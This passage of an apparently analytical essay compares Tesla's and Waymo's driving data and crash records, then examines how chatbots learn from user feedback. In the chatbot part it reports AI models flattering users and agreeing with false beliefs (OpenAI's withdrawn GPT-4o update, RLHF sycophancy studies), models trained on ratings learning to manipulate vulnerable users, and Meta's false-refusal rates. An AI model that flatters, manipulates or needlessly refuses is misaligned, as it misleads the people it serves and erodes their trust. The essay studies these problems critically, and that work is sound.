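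More data makes a map safer only if the company acts on it. In 2022 a man in Hickory, North Carolina, drowned when he drove off a bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier. His family sued Google, alleging that Google Maps had directed him over the bridge and that local people had already reported the error. If an average of one phone a day crosses a bridge, a week with none would happen by chance only about once in a thousand weeks, so even a small map company should have had enough data after nine years to suspect that the road was closed.

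## Self-driving fleets: whether the amount or the kind of data decides

Tesla and Waymo both put self-driving software on public roads early, but they collect different data. Tesla sells cars with a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and collects data while customers use it. Waymo runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel and covers far fewer miles. Comparing the two helps show whether a flywheel depends on the amount or the kind of data a company collects.

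### What the mileage figures count

Tesla's customers had driven about 17 billion miles (27.5 billion kilometres) with driver assistance by early November 2026, according to a Tesla figure relayed by a Chinese social media account (热点聚焦, 2026, *特斯拉：截至2026年11月，特斯拉辅助驾驶已陪伴全球车主行驶超275亿公里*). The post does not specify which systems the figure includes, but it probably refers to FSD. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* reported that milestone in early May, when the fleet was adding about 29 million miles a day. Reaching 17 billion by November would take about 38 million a day, which is plausible for a fast-growing fleet. Active FSD subscriptions stood at 1.74 million in the third quarter, 67% more than a year earlier (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*).

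Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). At their recent pace, Tesla's customers drive about that far with driver assistance each week. Waymo's count starts in 2020 and includes miles without passengers. Nearly half of its California miles are now driven empty (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), though an empty car records the road just as well.

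Tesla also has a robotaxi service, which began in June 2025 with human safety monitors in the cars. On December 2, 2026, the company announced that the service had passed 10 million miles. 每日经济新闻's *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务累计里程已超1000万英里* (2026) describes all of them as driverless, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that the total may include supervised miles. Tesla had reported about 2 million driverless miles by the end of September, and its best week up to mid-October added 558,000. For driverless miles alone to reach 10 million, the weekly figure would have had to keep growing by 15% to 20% a week, which is possible because Tesla had been reporting double-digit weekly growth.

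| Company and figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, about 17 billion miles | To early November 2026 | Customers' driving with driver assistance |
| Tesla, 10 million miles | Announced December 2, 2026 | Robotaxi miles, perhaps including some with a safety monitor |
| Tesla, 558,000 miles a week | Best week to mid-October 2026 | Robotaxi miles with no safety monitor |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | To the end of June 2026 | Miles with no human driver |
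| Waymo, 3.90 million miles a week | Average for April to June 2026 | Miles with no human driver |

Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends, so the weekly figures compare Tesla's autumn with Waymo's spring.

### How a fleet finds rare events

Most driving is uneventful, so software in the car has to pick out the few seconds worth uploading. In a 2021 conference talk, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, explained how the company did this while training cars to judge distance and speed by camera alone. Engineers wrote 221 triggers, small tests that ran in customers' cars and saved a clip when, for example, the camera and the radar disagreed about the car ahead.

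Other software then labelled the clips. Labelling is easier afterwards than on the road because later frames show what an unclear object was. Tesla retrained its network and ran the new version in customers' cars in shadow mode, where it makes predictions but does not steer or brake. Clips of its remaining mistakes became the next batch. After seven rounds, Tesla had about a million clips of ten seconds each.

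Engineers can also turn a clip into a test. The simplest method is to replay the recording and check what the new software would have done, but then the other traffic can't react. If the new software brakes earlier than the original car did, the van behind keeps moving as it did in the recording. Waymo uses closed-loop simulation, in which the surrounding traffic responds to the car. Engineers can change the speed of the van or the width of the road to find out whether a fix works beyond the event that prompted it. Waymo also searches its simulations for dangerous situations that its cars have not yet encountered.

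Tesla's scale should help most at the start of this process. A hazard that a car meets once in 10 million miles turns up nearly four times a day in Tesla's customer fleet, but only about once every 18 days in Waymo's. Tesla still has to recognise the hazard, however. If the trigger that saves a clip also goes off by mistake once in 10,000 miles, it will save 3,800 useless clips a day along with the four useful ones. If a hazard doesn't set off a trigger, no clip is saved.

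### What models learn from human drivers

Waymo's 2025 scaling study is the best published evidence on how much driving data helps. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models, ranging from 900,000 to 118 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model received the positions of nearby road users over the past five seconds and predicted their movements over the next eleven. The recordings covered about 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles.

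With a fixed amount of computing, a developer can train a large model on few examples or a small model on many. Baniodeh and colleagues looked for the best balance at seven levels of computing. If C is the amount of computing, they found:

best model size ∝ C^0.63

best number of examples ∝ C^0.44

With ten times as much computing, the best model is about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. The exponent for model size is roughly 1.5 times the exponent for data, so the paper describes the best model size as growing 1.5 times as fast as the dataset. Even so, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model for the same amount of computing. Driving therefore needs much more data per parameter, perhaps because so much driving is straight ahead.

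When model and data grew together in this way, prediction error fell as a power law in the amount of computing used, as it does for language models. The curve flattened slightly at the largest amounts of computing. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the limited dataset and simplified scene descriptions caused this, but they can't rule out that some of the remaining error comes from unpredictable behaviour.

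They also let the models drive in a closed-loop simulator. A run failed if the car caused a collision, or if it travelled a much longer or shorter distance along its route than the human driver had. Failures became rarer as computing increased, so better prediction led to better driving, at least in simulation.

All the recordings came from human safety drivers, so the results show that driving data are valuable, but not that a company needs a driverless fleet to collect them. Tesla's customers drive 5.6 million miles in under four hours. Hired drivers, at an assumed wage of $50 an hour, could record 447,000 hours for about $22 million, plus the cost of the cars and sensors.

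The study also suggests that a car can learn by watching others. Models trained only on the movements of other road users could still predict what Waymo's own car would do, and ten miles of observed driving were as useful for training as two or three miles driven by a safety driver. But Waymo's sensors recorded all the observations, so footage from ordinary dashboard cameras might be less useful.

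### Data from the software's own mistakes

Naumann and colleagues give more reason to doubt that data from human driving is enough. Their model's predictions were still improving slowly at 8,192 hours of data, but when the model steered a car along a simulated highway, extra data stopped helping after 256 hours. The car still left the road about once a kilometre, and neither a larger planning network nor altered training images fixed the problem.

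Models trained on recordings of human driving can make steering errors partly because of covariate shift, a mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the model gets into when it drives. Human drivers seldom drift to the edge of a lane, so their recordings contain few examples of how to get back. A model that drifts slightly is therefore in an unfamiliar position, where it steers a little worse and drifts further. One remedy is to collect these near-failures, label each with the correct recovery and retrain the model.

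In Waymo's simulator, by contrast, driving kept improving with scale. The two experiments differ too much to say why their results differ. For example, Waymo's model received a clean description of lanes and road users, while Naumann and colleagues' model worked from camera images.

The mix of data matters as well as the amount. Turns made up 5% of Naumann and colleagues' dataset, and the model's error on turns was about twice its error when keeping to a lane. Another thousand hours of motorway driving would add few examples of turns.

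Driver-assistance data are better in this respect than recordings of ordinary human driving. When FSD drifts and the driver grabs the wheel, the clip contains both the software's mistake and the driver's correction. Such clips are close to the near-failure data that Naumann and colleagues recommend, and Tesla gets them from customers who pay for the software.

Driverless data have the advantage of showing what happens when nobody steps in. If the software hesitates at a junction, a Tesla owner can fix the problem by pressing the accelerator, but a robotaxi may wait until a queue forms and an impatient driver swerves around it, a new danger that Tesla's customers would rarely record. Owners can also switch FSD off wherever they don't trust it, so Tesla may get the least data on how its software behaves where it is weakest.

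### Waymo's "false summit" and Tesla's case for scale

In August 2026 Waymo called improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone a "false summit". It argues that software matures only when it is solely responsible for the driving, because human supervisors compensate for difficulties without noticing. Waymo also insists on several kinds of sensor. Lidar measures shapes precisely, cameras read signs and traffic lights, and radar works through heavy rain, fog and dust. A detailed map gives the system prior knowledge of the road, and a separate safety system in the car checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic law.

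Many of Waymo's rivals prefer end-to-end systems, in which one neural network turns sensor data directly into steering and braking. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that Waymo had tried such systems and they did not meet its safety bar at the scale at which it operates. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends also favour the company with the longest record.

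Tesla relies on cameras, which are cheap enough to put in every car it sells, and its customers pay for the cars that collect the data. If extra sensors cost, say, $5,000 a car, fitting them to a million cars would cost $5 billion. Tesla has long argued that people drive by sight, so a good enough neural network should too. On this view, unusual events matter most, and the company with the most cars on the road will see the most of them. Carscoops counts more than a million FSD-equipped vehicles and treats them as Tesla's advantage over Waymo.

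According to Electrek, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, first suggested that 6 billion miles of data would be enough for safe unsupervised driving, then raised the figure to about 10 billion in January 2026. The fleet passed 10 billion in May, but customers still had to supervise their cars. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that in October Tesla promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars for 2027.

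The missed threshold is stronger evidence against Musk's numbers than against the strategy, because nobody can calculate in advance how many miles are enough and Tesla is still adding them quickly. Waymo's success doesn't settle the argument either, because Waymo has always had both the extra sensors and the driverless miles. If cameras alone are inadequate, Tesla could be struggling because of its sensors rather than because its data come from supervised driving.

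### Waymo's crash comparison

Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas over the same period. Waymo (2026) gives results for more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from Waymo's percentages and its estimates of how many crashes it avoided.

| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's crashes |
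|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 94% | 47 | about 50 | about 3 |
| Airbag deployment | 82% | 305 | about 370 | about 67 |
| Any injury | 82% | 707 | about 860 | about 155 |

Chance can't explain a difference between 50 serious crashes and three. If the estimate of 50 is right, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 80% to 99%, allowing only for chance. In September Waymo extended the comparison to 271 million miles and reported 95% fewer serious crashes (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026) and 841 injury crashes avoided (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). Loupia calls the results promising but cautions that they depend on the method.

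Human and self-driving crash rates are hard to compare mainly because they come from different records. Human crash rates rely largely on police reports, and many drivers never call the police. The US road safety agency estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, a figure that Tesla cites in its safety report. A fair comparison has to add these missing crashes to the human total. But even without a correction of that size, Waymo's advantage on injury crashes would fall only from 82% to about 74%. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher whom Waymo quotes, thinks the company handles the different sources carefully and finds the consistency between cities reassuring.

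Results for a single city can be weak evidence. Waymo had no serious crashes in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where it estimates that human drivers would have had 1.2. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would also have no serious crashes over that distance about 30% of the time. Waymo has stronger evidence there on airbag and injury crashes, which are more common. Even its national record covers too few miles to support strong conclusions about deaths, since Americans have only a little over one road death per 100 million miles.

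It is also fairly easy to be safer than the average human driver, because the average includes drunk and exhausted people and old cars without automatic emergency braking. Waymo's figures don't show how much safer its cars would be than a sober driver in a new car.

Independent researchers have reached a similar but less dramatic result. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes a study of roughly 50 million miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception.

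Waymo's cars are clearly safer than average human drivers, but the record doesn't show them improving with more miles. Electrek reports an 82% reduction in airbag crashes over Waymo's first 127 million miles, and the figure was still 82% at 220 million. The reduction in serious crashes rose from 90% to 94%, but there were only about three such crashes in total, so one more or fewer would account for much of the change. The software may have improved while the driving became harder, since Waymo added airports and a new city during this period. Further learning also won't prevent some crashes, such as those where people run into a stationary robotaxi.

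### What Tesla's crash figures leave open

Electrek reports Tesla's figures as one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. That is an eight-fold difference, but Tesla considers manually driven Teslas a better comparison. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence for regulators, reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. This would make FSD roughly two to three times as safe as driving a Tesla manually, so much of the eight-fold difference probably comes from Teslas being newer than the average car and from differences in who drives them. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, notes that the average American car is more than 12 years old, and dismisses Tesla's report as marketing.

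Even a perfect comparison would measure the software and the human supervisor together. Suppose they have one major collision every 5 million miles. The software alone might crash every 100,000 miles, with the driver preventing 98% of those crashes, or every 2.5 million miles, with the driver preventing half. Tesla couldn't tell which is true from the collision rate, even after another 17 billion supervised miles, but it can learn something by simulating what would have happened without each human intervention.

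Tesla's robotaxis give more direct evidence. They had 14 reported crashes in roughly their first 800,000 miles, up to February 2026, which Electrek puts at about four times the human rate in similar conditions. Most of those miles had a safety monitor on board. Tesla later claimed "zero notable incidents" in more than 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Human drivers would have a roughly one in five chance of driving that far without an injury crash, assuming those in Tesla's cities have such crashes as often as those in Waymo's comparison. Tesla has now announced 10 million miles, which would be enough for a useful comparison if it publishes how many were driverless and every crash that occurred.

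### Data, money and engineering

The amount of data has not decided the contest between Tesla and Waymo. Tesla's customers have driven about 60 times as far with driver assistance as Waymo's cars have without a driver, yet in its best week Tesla's robotaxi fleet covered a seventh of the distance Waymo's usually covers in a week. Those supervised miles may have helped Tesla start a driverless service, but Waymo started one first.

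The kind of data can't be the whole explanation either. Waymo had almost no driverless miles when it opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. It had relied on hired safety drivers, expensive sensors, maps, simulation and more than a decade of funding from Google. A company can evidently begin without driverless data, though such data may be very useful for finding the last rare failures and are the best proof of safety.

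Money still matters. Tesla spent $2.76 billion on research and development in the third quarter of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier, though some of that went to robots and other projects. Kothari notes that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles. Tesla's robotaxis took about eighteen months. Tesla's supervised data helped, but so did having much better AI methods and computers than Waymo had in 2010.

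Robotaxi mileage also depends heavily on things other than product quality. A company can drive more miles by buying more cars, even if they carry no passengers, or by moving into states with looser rules. Most of Tesla's robotaxis operate in Texas and Florida, where companies face fewer restrictions.

The record therefore supports money and engineering as the main reason both companies have driverless cars, though a flywheel probably helps once the cars are on the road. A better test, which neither company has published, would be to train the same model with and without data from driverless operation and compare how the two versions drive.

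Tesla has grown despite Waymo's lead. In the week ending October 18, Tesla's cars covered 438,000 driverless miles in Austin, slightly more than the 406,000 a week that Waymo had averaged there in the spring. Tesla has also not adopted Waymo's precautions. Waymo has run a public driverless service for six years, but Tesla, its most prominent American rival, still uses neither lidar nor the detailed maps that Waymo recommends.

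## Chatbots: what user feedback does to quality and to safety

Chatbot developers can test a change on many people within a week, so they have better evidence than robotaxi companies on how much usage data improves a product. Meta and the Chinese technology company Tencent have published results from products in daily use. But people may like a chatbot answer that harms them, a problem that is much less serious for self-driving cars.

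### From ratings to a reward model

A thumbs-up tells a developer about one reply in one conversation. To score replies that nobody has rated, developers use a reward model like Meta's, which learns from people's choices between pairs of replies. It gives each reply a score, r, such that:

probability that people prefer reply A to reply B = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A and B have the same score, the predicted probability that a person chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point more than B, and to 88% if A scores two points more. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match people's actual choices as closely as possible.

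Ordinary users rarely compare two replies. Developers can instead train models to predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up, ask for another reply or continue the conversation, and add these predictions to the main score.

Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scores are predictions of approval, so if people tend to approve of something harmful, the next version will probably do more of it.

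### What Meta gained from its flywheel

Meta tested the first seven versions of its character model mostly on its own staff and contractors. It launched the characters publicly in July 2024 and released eight more versions by March 2025. For each of the eight, Nie and colleagues report the result of a week-long comparison with the version then in use. Breadth measures how regularly people used the characters, and depth measures how much they used them, excluding non-users. An asterisk marks a change that could be due to chance.

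| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4%* | +3.5%* |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4%* |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | +0.1%* | −2.9% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | +0.4%* | +5.0% |

Six of the eight versions beat the baseline on both breadth and depth, according to Nie and colleagues' figures. They write that seven did, but version 8 failed to beat it on breadth and version 12 failed to beat it on depth. If every change had lasted and built on the one before, breadth would have risen by about 21% and depth by about 74%. The true gains are probably smaller, since some people use a new version more for a week because it is new.

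Some of the gains also had little to do with user data. Version 9 could draw pictures on request, which accounts for its whole gain in breadth. Version 10 could send pictures unprompted, which was the main reason for its gain. In another test, a better reinforcement learning method added 1.5% to breadth. A rival could copy all of these changes without Meta's users.

The best evidence for the flywheel comes from an experiment in which Meta trained the same starting model on two sets of messages, one from conversations with the latest version and the other from conversations with earlier versions. The model trained on the newer messages had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth, so recent conversations were considerably more useful for training than old ones.

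Meta's reward models went out of date too. One trained on data up to September 2024 picked the preferred reply 73% of the time in that month's data, but only 56% to 58% in the next three batches, where guessing would have scored 50%. Training on the later batches raised accuracy on those batches but added less than two percentage points on September's. An entrant therefore needs current users but doesn't need to match the incumbent's years of records.

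### Users' ratings and paid annotators

Trained annotators supplied Meta's main reward signal. Users supplied many of the messages that the model practised on, but Meta gave their ratings only a small role. It predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, and used those predictions as extra scores when choosing training examples. Nie and colleagues don't estimate how much of the improvement came from the annotators.

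They decided against using these signals directly in reinforcement learning because the signals were biased. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when characters tend to thank or flatter them, so a model trained on thumbs-ups learned to favour flattery. Users also often skipped clarifying questions and rated the final answer, which taught the model to favour long answers over useful questions. And because some kinds of conversation attract more positive ratings than others, the model could predict ratings from the topic without assessing the reply.

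Annotators also disagree with one another. When Meta tested a reward model on pairs where three annotators all agreed, training raised its accuracy from 67% to 71%. When it tested the model against one randomly chosen annotator, accuracy rose only from 59% to 60%.

Version 12 shows that training too hard on an imperfect score can make a chatbot less engaging. The reward model scored version 12's replies above its predecessor's 71% of the time on users' messages, but only 44% on internal ones. Users then spent less time with it. Meta concluded that this preference rate should stay below 65%. Nie and colleagues write that later versions stayed below that limit, but their appendix gives 68% for version 14, which had the largest gain in breadth, so the limit is a rough guide at best.

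Meta discovered the problem with version 12 because people used it less. An engagement test can catch faults that users dislike, but faults that users enjoy will raise the score.

### Rule-breaking and refusals

Meta reports that "instruction violations" fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. These are cases where a character departs from its creator's description, for example by using the wrong tone or refusing to discuss a suitable topic. Most are not safety violations. The rate had fallen to 7.5% by the last version before the public launch, so nearly all the improvement came from internal testing and annotation. On a broader set of tests, the rate fell only from about 27% to 16%.

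Annotators also marked false refusals, meaning refusals of harmless requests. On internal messages, these fell from 19.6% to 14.6%, after a peak of 29% in version 5. On users' messages, the main text reports a fall from over 20% to under 5%, but the appendix inconsistently gives 48.8% for version 9 and 20.4% for version 15.

Nie and colleagues publish no rate of harmful replies, though Meta blocks those that its safety software flags. A chatbot that answered every request would have no false refusals, so fewer false refusals alone can't show that Meta's characters became better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones.

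### Learning from programmers' corrections

A correction gives a developer more information than a rating does, because it includes a better answer. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent uses corrections to improve a tool that suggests code as programmers type.

The tool records the code before and after the cursor, then waits until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code. Tencent treats whatever the programmer has left between the two recorded sections as the correct answer. A second language model shortens it to what someone could check in a few seconds. Tencent filters out errors, passwords and malicious code, and trains the tool to produce what remains. The training data also includes examples where the right response is to suggest nothing.

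Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers at Tencent Cloud accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside users, acceptance was 25.0% with the old model and 37.6% with the new one. This is across-user learning, since people who had not supplied the corrections benefited from them. The proportion of code written by the tool rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3% at Tencent Cloud, so part of the gain in acceptance may have come from the tool making fewer or shorter suggestions.

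Dong and colleagues call the resulting advantage a "strategic moat", but judging from their numbers, a rival could overcome it. They used a fixed set of 50,000 examples for their main experiments and spent the five months improving how they extracted and filtered the data. The tool receives about 2.7 million requests a day. If one request in a hundred produced a usable example, Tencent could collect 50,000 in two days, and a rival with a hundredth of its users could do so in six months.

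The moat could be wider if much larger datasets keep improving quality. In an offline test on Python code, quality was still rising as the training set grew from 30,000 to 200,000 examples. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that improvement can continue as use grows, though the test measured only how closely the tool's suggestions matched reference code.

Corrections to code are probably a safer signal than thumbs-ups, because a programmer usually needs the program to work. But programmers also leave quick fixes in place, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge, so a tool trained on the code they keep can learn insecure shortcuts as well as good solutions.

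### OpenAI's flattering update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 flattered users, a fault that users enjoy. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI added that it had combined several changes, including users' ratings, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

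OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged flattery, but none of its release tests measured it. The tests that could block a release mainly covered direct harm by malicious users and did not cover cases where a chatbot encouraged an ordinary person's bad decision.

The company finished the rollout on a Friday and recognised the problem by Sunday. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The response was quick, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

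Accounts differ on how clear the warnings were. OpenAI says testers had not explicitly flagged flattery, though some felt the model was slightly off. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI had made daily and weekly return rates its key measures of success, and that the update won its tests because people came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone reportedly warned that it was too sycophantic. If so, OpenAI needed to give its testers more authority as well as add better tests.

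OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and let problems such as deception or unreliability block a release even when users reacted well. It also planned early trials with volunteers and promised to publish the known limitations of each update.

Meta had run into the same bias in thumbs-ups. The last version in its study came out a month before OpenAI's update, so Meta probably learned this from its own users, not from OpenAI's mistake. Meta published the finding in March 2026, almost a year too late to help OpenAI. If companies don't share what they learn from deployment, each can run into the same problem.

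### Why training on approval can increase flattery

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when reward training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. In the simplest case, every reply that agrees gets one score and every reply that corrects the user gets another. Then:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(βg)

Here g is the extra score for agreeing, and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose a model agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time and g is 1. Training raises this rate to 40% if β is 1, and to 65% if β is 2. If correction instead scores one point more than agreement, and β is 1, the rate falls to 8%. The same method can therefore increase or reduce flattery, depending on which responses the reward model scores higher.

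Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on questions that each contained a user's mistake. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers chose the highest-scoring reply from a growing number of candidates, flattery increased on those questions and decreased on the others.

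Developers could correct this by subtracting the extra score for agreement, but they would need software that reliably recognises when a reply endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues also suggest, without testing it, that ratings are more biased when people rate their own conversations. Someone who believes a false claim will often prefer the reply that accepts it. If they are right, ratings from deployment are more biased towards agreement than ratings from independent annotators, and collecting more of them won't remove the bias.

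Evidence from real conversations partly supports the concern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort users' beliefs, judgements or actions. They found severe risks to users' grasp of reality in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users rated those with a moderate or severe risk more positively than average.

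Ratings were also above average when people seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. A rating therefore reflects harm only if the user notices it before rating the conversation. These comparisons can't show how the same people would have rated a safer reply.

Sharma and colleagues then tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. When they used it to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 difficult messages, the proportion of risky replies hardly changed. So a broader reward signal can avoid much of the bias in raw ratings, though this one did not reduce the risk.

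Averages can also hide harm to a few people. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated users' ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. If manipulation raised approval among that 2% from 50% to 100%, average approval would rise by one percentage point, which a company might count as a small improvement.

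Removing users' ratings from training would not solve the whole problem. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that tuning models for warmth, without users' ratings, raised their error rate by 7.6 percentage points, and by 11 points when the user had stated a belief. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, and argues that developers have little reason to reduce this affirmation because it increases engagement.

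### What deployment can teach about misuse

OpenAI has long argued for releasing AI gradually, because real use reveals problems that laboratory tests miss. Flattery is one example. OpenAI also says it now recognises how many people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that it will treat this use as a more important part of its safety work.

Attempts at abuse can also improve a company's filters. Suppose a new trick for getting forbidden answers appears in one conversation in a million, and investigators notice one attempt in ten. A company with 100 million conversations a day will notice it about ten times on the first day. A company with 1 million will take about ten days to notice it once. Either company can add the trick to its tests and train its filter to recognise variations, but the larger one can do so sooner.

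Companies can't depend on users' ratings to learn about misuse, because a fraudster who gets a convincing fake invoice has no reason to complain. They need reports from victims and outside researchers, and software and staff that look for suspicious patterns.

Gradual release limits a harm only if the company checks for that harm before expanding. OpenAI tried its April update on a small group first and, encouraged by the results, went ahead. Gradual release is also a poor defence against a harm that does serious damage even if it happens only once, such as help with a biological weapon. OpenAI says it tests before launch for the most severe risks it knows of.

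### ChatGPT's share of a growing market

ChatGPT's rivals grew quickly in 2025, according to figures from two analytics firms reported in *New Data* (Kantrowitz, 2026). They should have struggled to grow if usage data gave the leader an overwhelming advantage.

| Measure | ChatGPT | Google's Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Share of daily US app users, January 2025 | 69.1% | 14.7% |
| Share of daily US app users, January 2026 | 45.3% | 25.1% |
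| Web visits, January 2025 | 3.8 billion | 0.27 billion |
| Web visits, January 2026 | 5.7 billion | 2.0 billion |

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, rose from 1.6% to 15.2% of daily US app users over the same year. ChatGPT's share fell, but the whole market grew by 152%. If that figure counts users in the same way, ChatGPT's daily US app users increased by about 65%.

ChatGPT was thus collecting more data than before while its relative lead shrank. It had 14 times as many web visits as Gemini in January 2025 and just under three times as many a year later. If useful data is proportional to visits, and the learning curve has the illustrative exponent of 0.25 used earlier, ChatGPT's extra data would have made its error about 48% lower than Gemini's at the start of that period and 23% lower at the end. The calculation ignores older data and everything else that affects quality.

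Worldwide figures look more favourable to ChatGPT. *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, describes a study of mobile app use up to December 2025 in which ChatGPT had about 79% of the market, Gemini 12% and Claude under 1%. These figures cover more countries than Kantrowitz's and may use a different measure of use, so they don't contradict the fall in the United States.

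The study also found that each major release expanded the whole market, with little sign that one company's gain was another's loss. Co-author Daniel McCarthy cites a campaign to leave ChatGPT in February 2026. Claude gained many users, but OpenAI's total stayed roughly level. McCarthy and his colleagues warn that this may change when the market stops growing.

Kantrowitz reports that 20% of chatbot users had at least two apps at the end of 2025, up from 5% two years earlier. These users' conversations can improve each product they use, which reduces the leader's data advantage. They can also compare answers, but if a careful chatbot refuses a request, they can ask a less careful one.

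Software developers seem to switch even more easily. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a service through which developers can use hundreds of models. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek's models accounted for over half of the use of open models, whose weights anyone can download. A year later, no single open model accounted for more than about a quarter of that use. Some newcomers reached heavy use within weeks, which the paper attributes partly to "low switching friction".

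OpenRouter co-wrote the study, and its users probably value easy switching more than most people do. Even among them, some early users of a model stayed with it far longer than those who came later. A developer who finds a model that suits a particular job may have little reason to test every new one.

The figures to January 2026 show that the leader kept growing but could not keep rivals out. They are weaker evidence of how much user data matter, because Google could promote Gemini through its other products, and rivals can also improve through distillation. As in search, a company can gain users for reasons that have little to do with how much data it has.

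### Stored memories

Many chatbots now remember facts about a user from earlier conversations. Brcic (2025), in *The Memory Wars*, argues that this within-user learning may lock people in more strongly than any earlier technology. He thinks the value of a memory grows faster than its size, because the assistant can connect facts about different parts of someone's life. He offers no measurements, and the growing number of people with two assistants suggests that the effect was still limited in 2025.

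The longer a rival would take to rebuild an assistant's memory of a user, the more that memory discourages switching. Suppose the memory saves someone two minutes a day, and a new assistant catches up steadily over 30 days. That person would lose about half an hour in total by switching, which a slightly better product could make up for. If catching up took a year, they would lose about six hours.

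Brcic proposes laws that would let people take the memories a chatbot has stored about them to another company. A list of facts is easy to move, but a rival may not be able to use a record designed for another system. Moving memories could also spread faults, since a record full of a user's mistaken beliefs could encourage the next assistant to accept them. OpenAI found that memory made flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

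### Permission to train on conversations

A chatbot company also needs permission to use its customers' conversations. Until 2025, Anthropic generally did not train Claude on consumers' chats unless they had sent feedback or agreed to the training. In August 2025 it announced that it would train on the chats of consumers who did not opt out, and keep those chats for up to five years instead of the usual 30 days. Existing users had to choose that autumn, on a form that had permission switched on by default.

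OpenAI and Google already trained on consumers' chats unless people changed their settings, so by the end of 2025 all three companies had similar rules for consumers. All three also excluded business customers' data by default. Meta went further that December, when it began using conversations with its AI to choose ads and posts in most countries.

Anthropic moved towards the larger companies' practice, much as Yahoo did when it lengthened its retention of search logs in 2011. The timing doesn't prove Anthropic was copying them, since any developer has its own reasons to want more data. Anthropic said the chats would help it build more capable models and detect harmful use more accurately.

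Privacy terms can spread more easily than most safeguards when changing them gives a company more data and drives away few customers. Here the common rule became less protective of privacy, although it may also have given Anthropic better data for its safety filters.

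## Self-driving rules: which safety measures regulators adopted

A state can take a robotaxi company off the road no matter how much data the company has. People who think accidents, liability and licensing set the safety standard therefore expect companies to adopt whatever precautions they need to keep their permits. They also expect companies to learn which precautions matter by seeing competitors lose their permits. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2023, are the best evidence for this view.

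### Uber and Cruise

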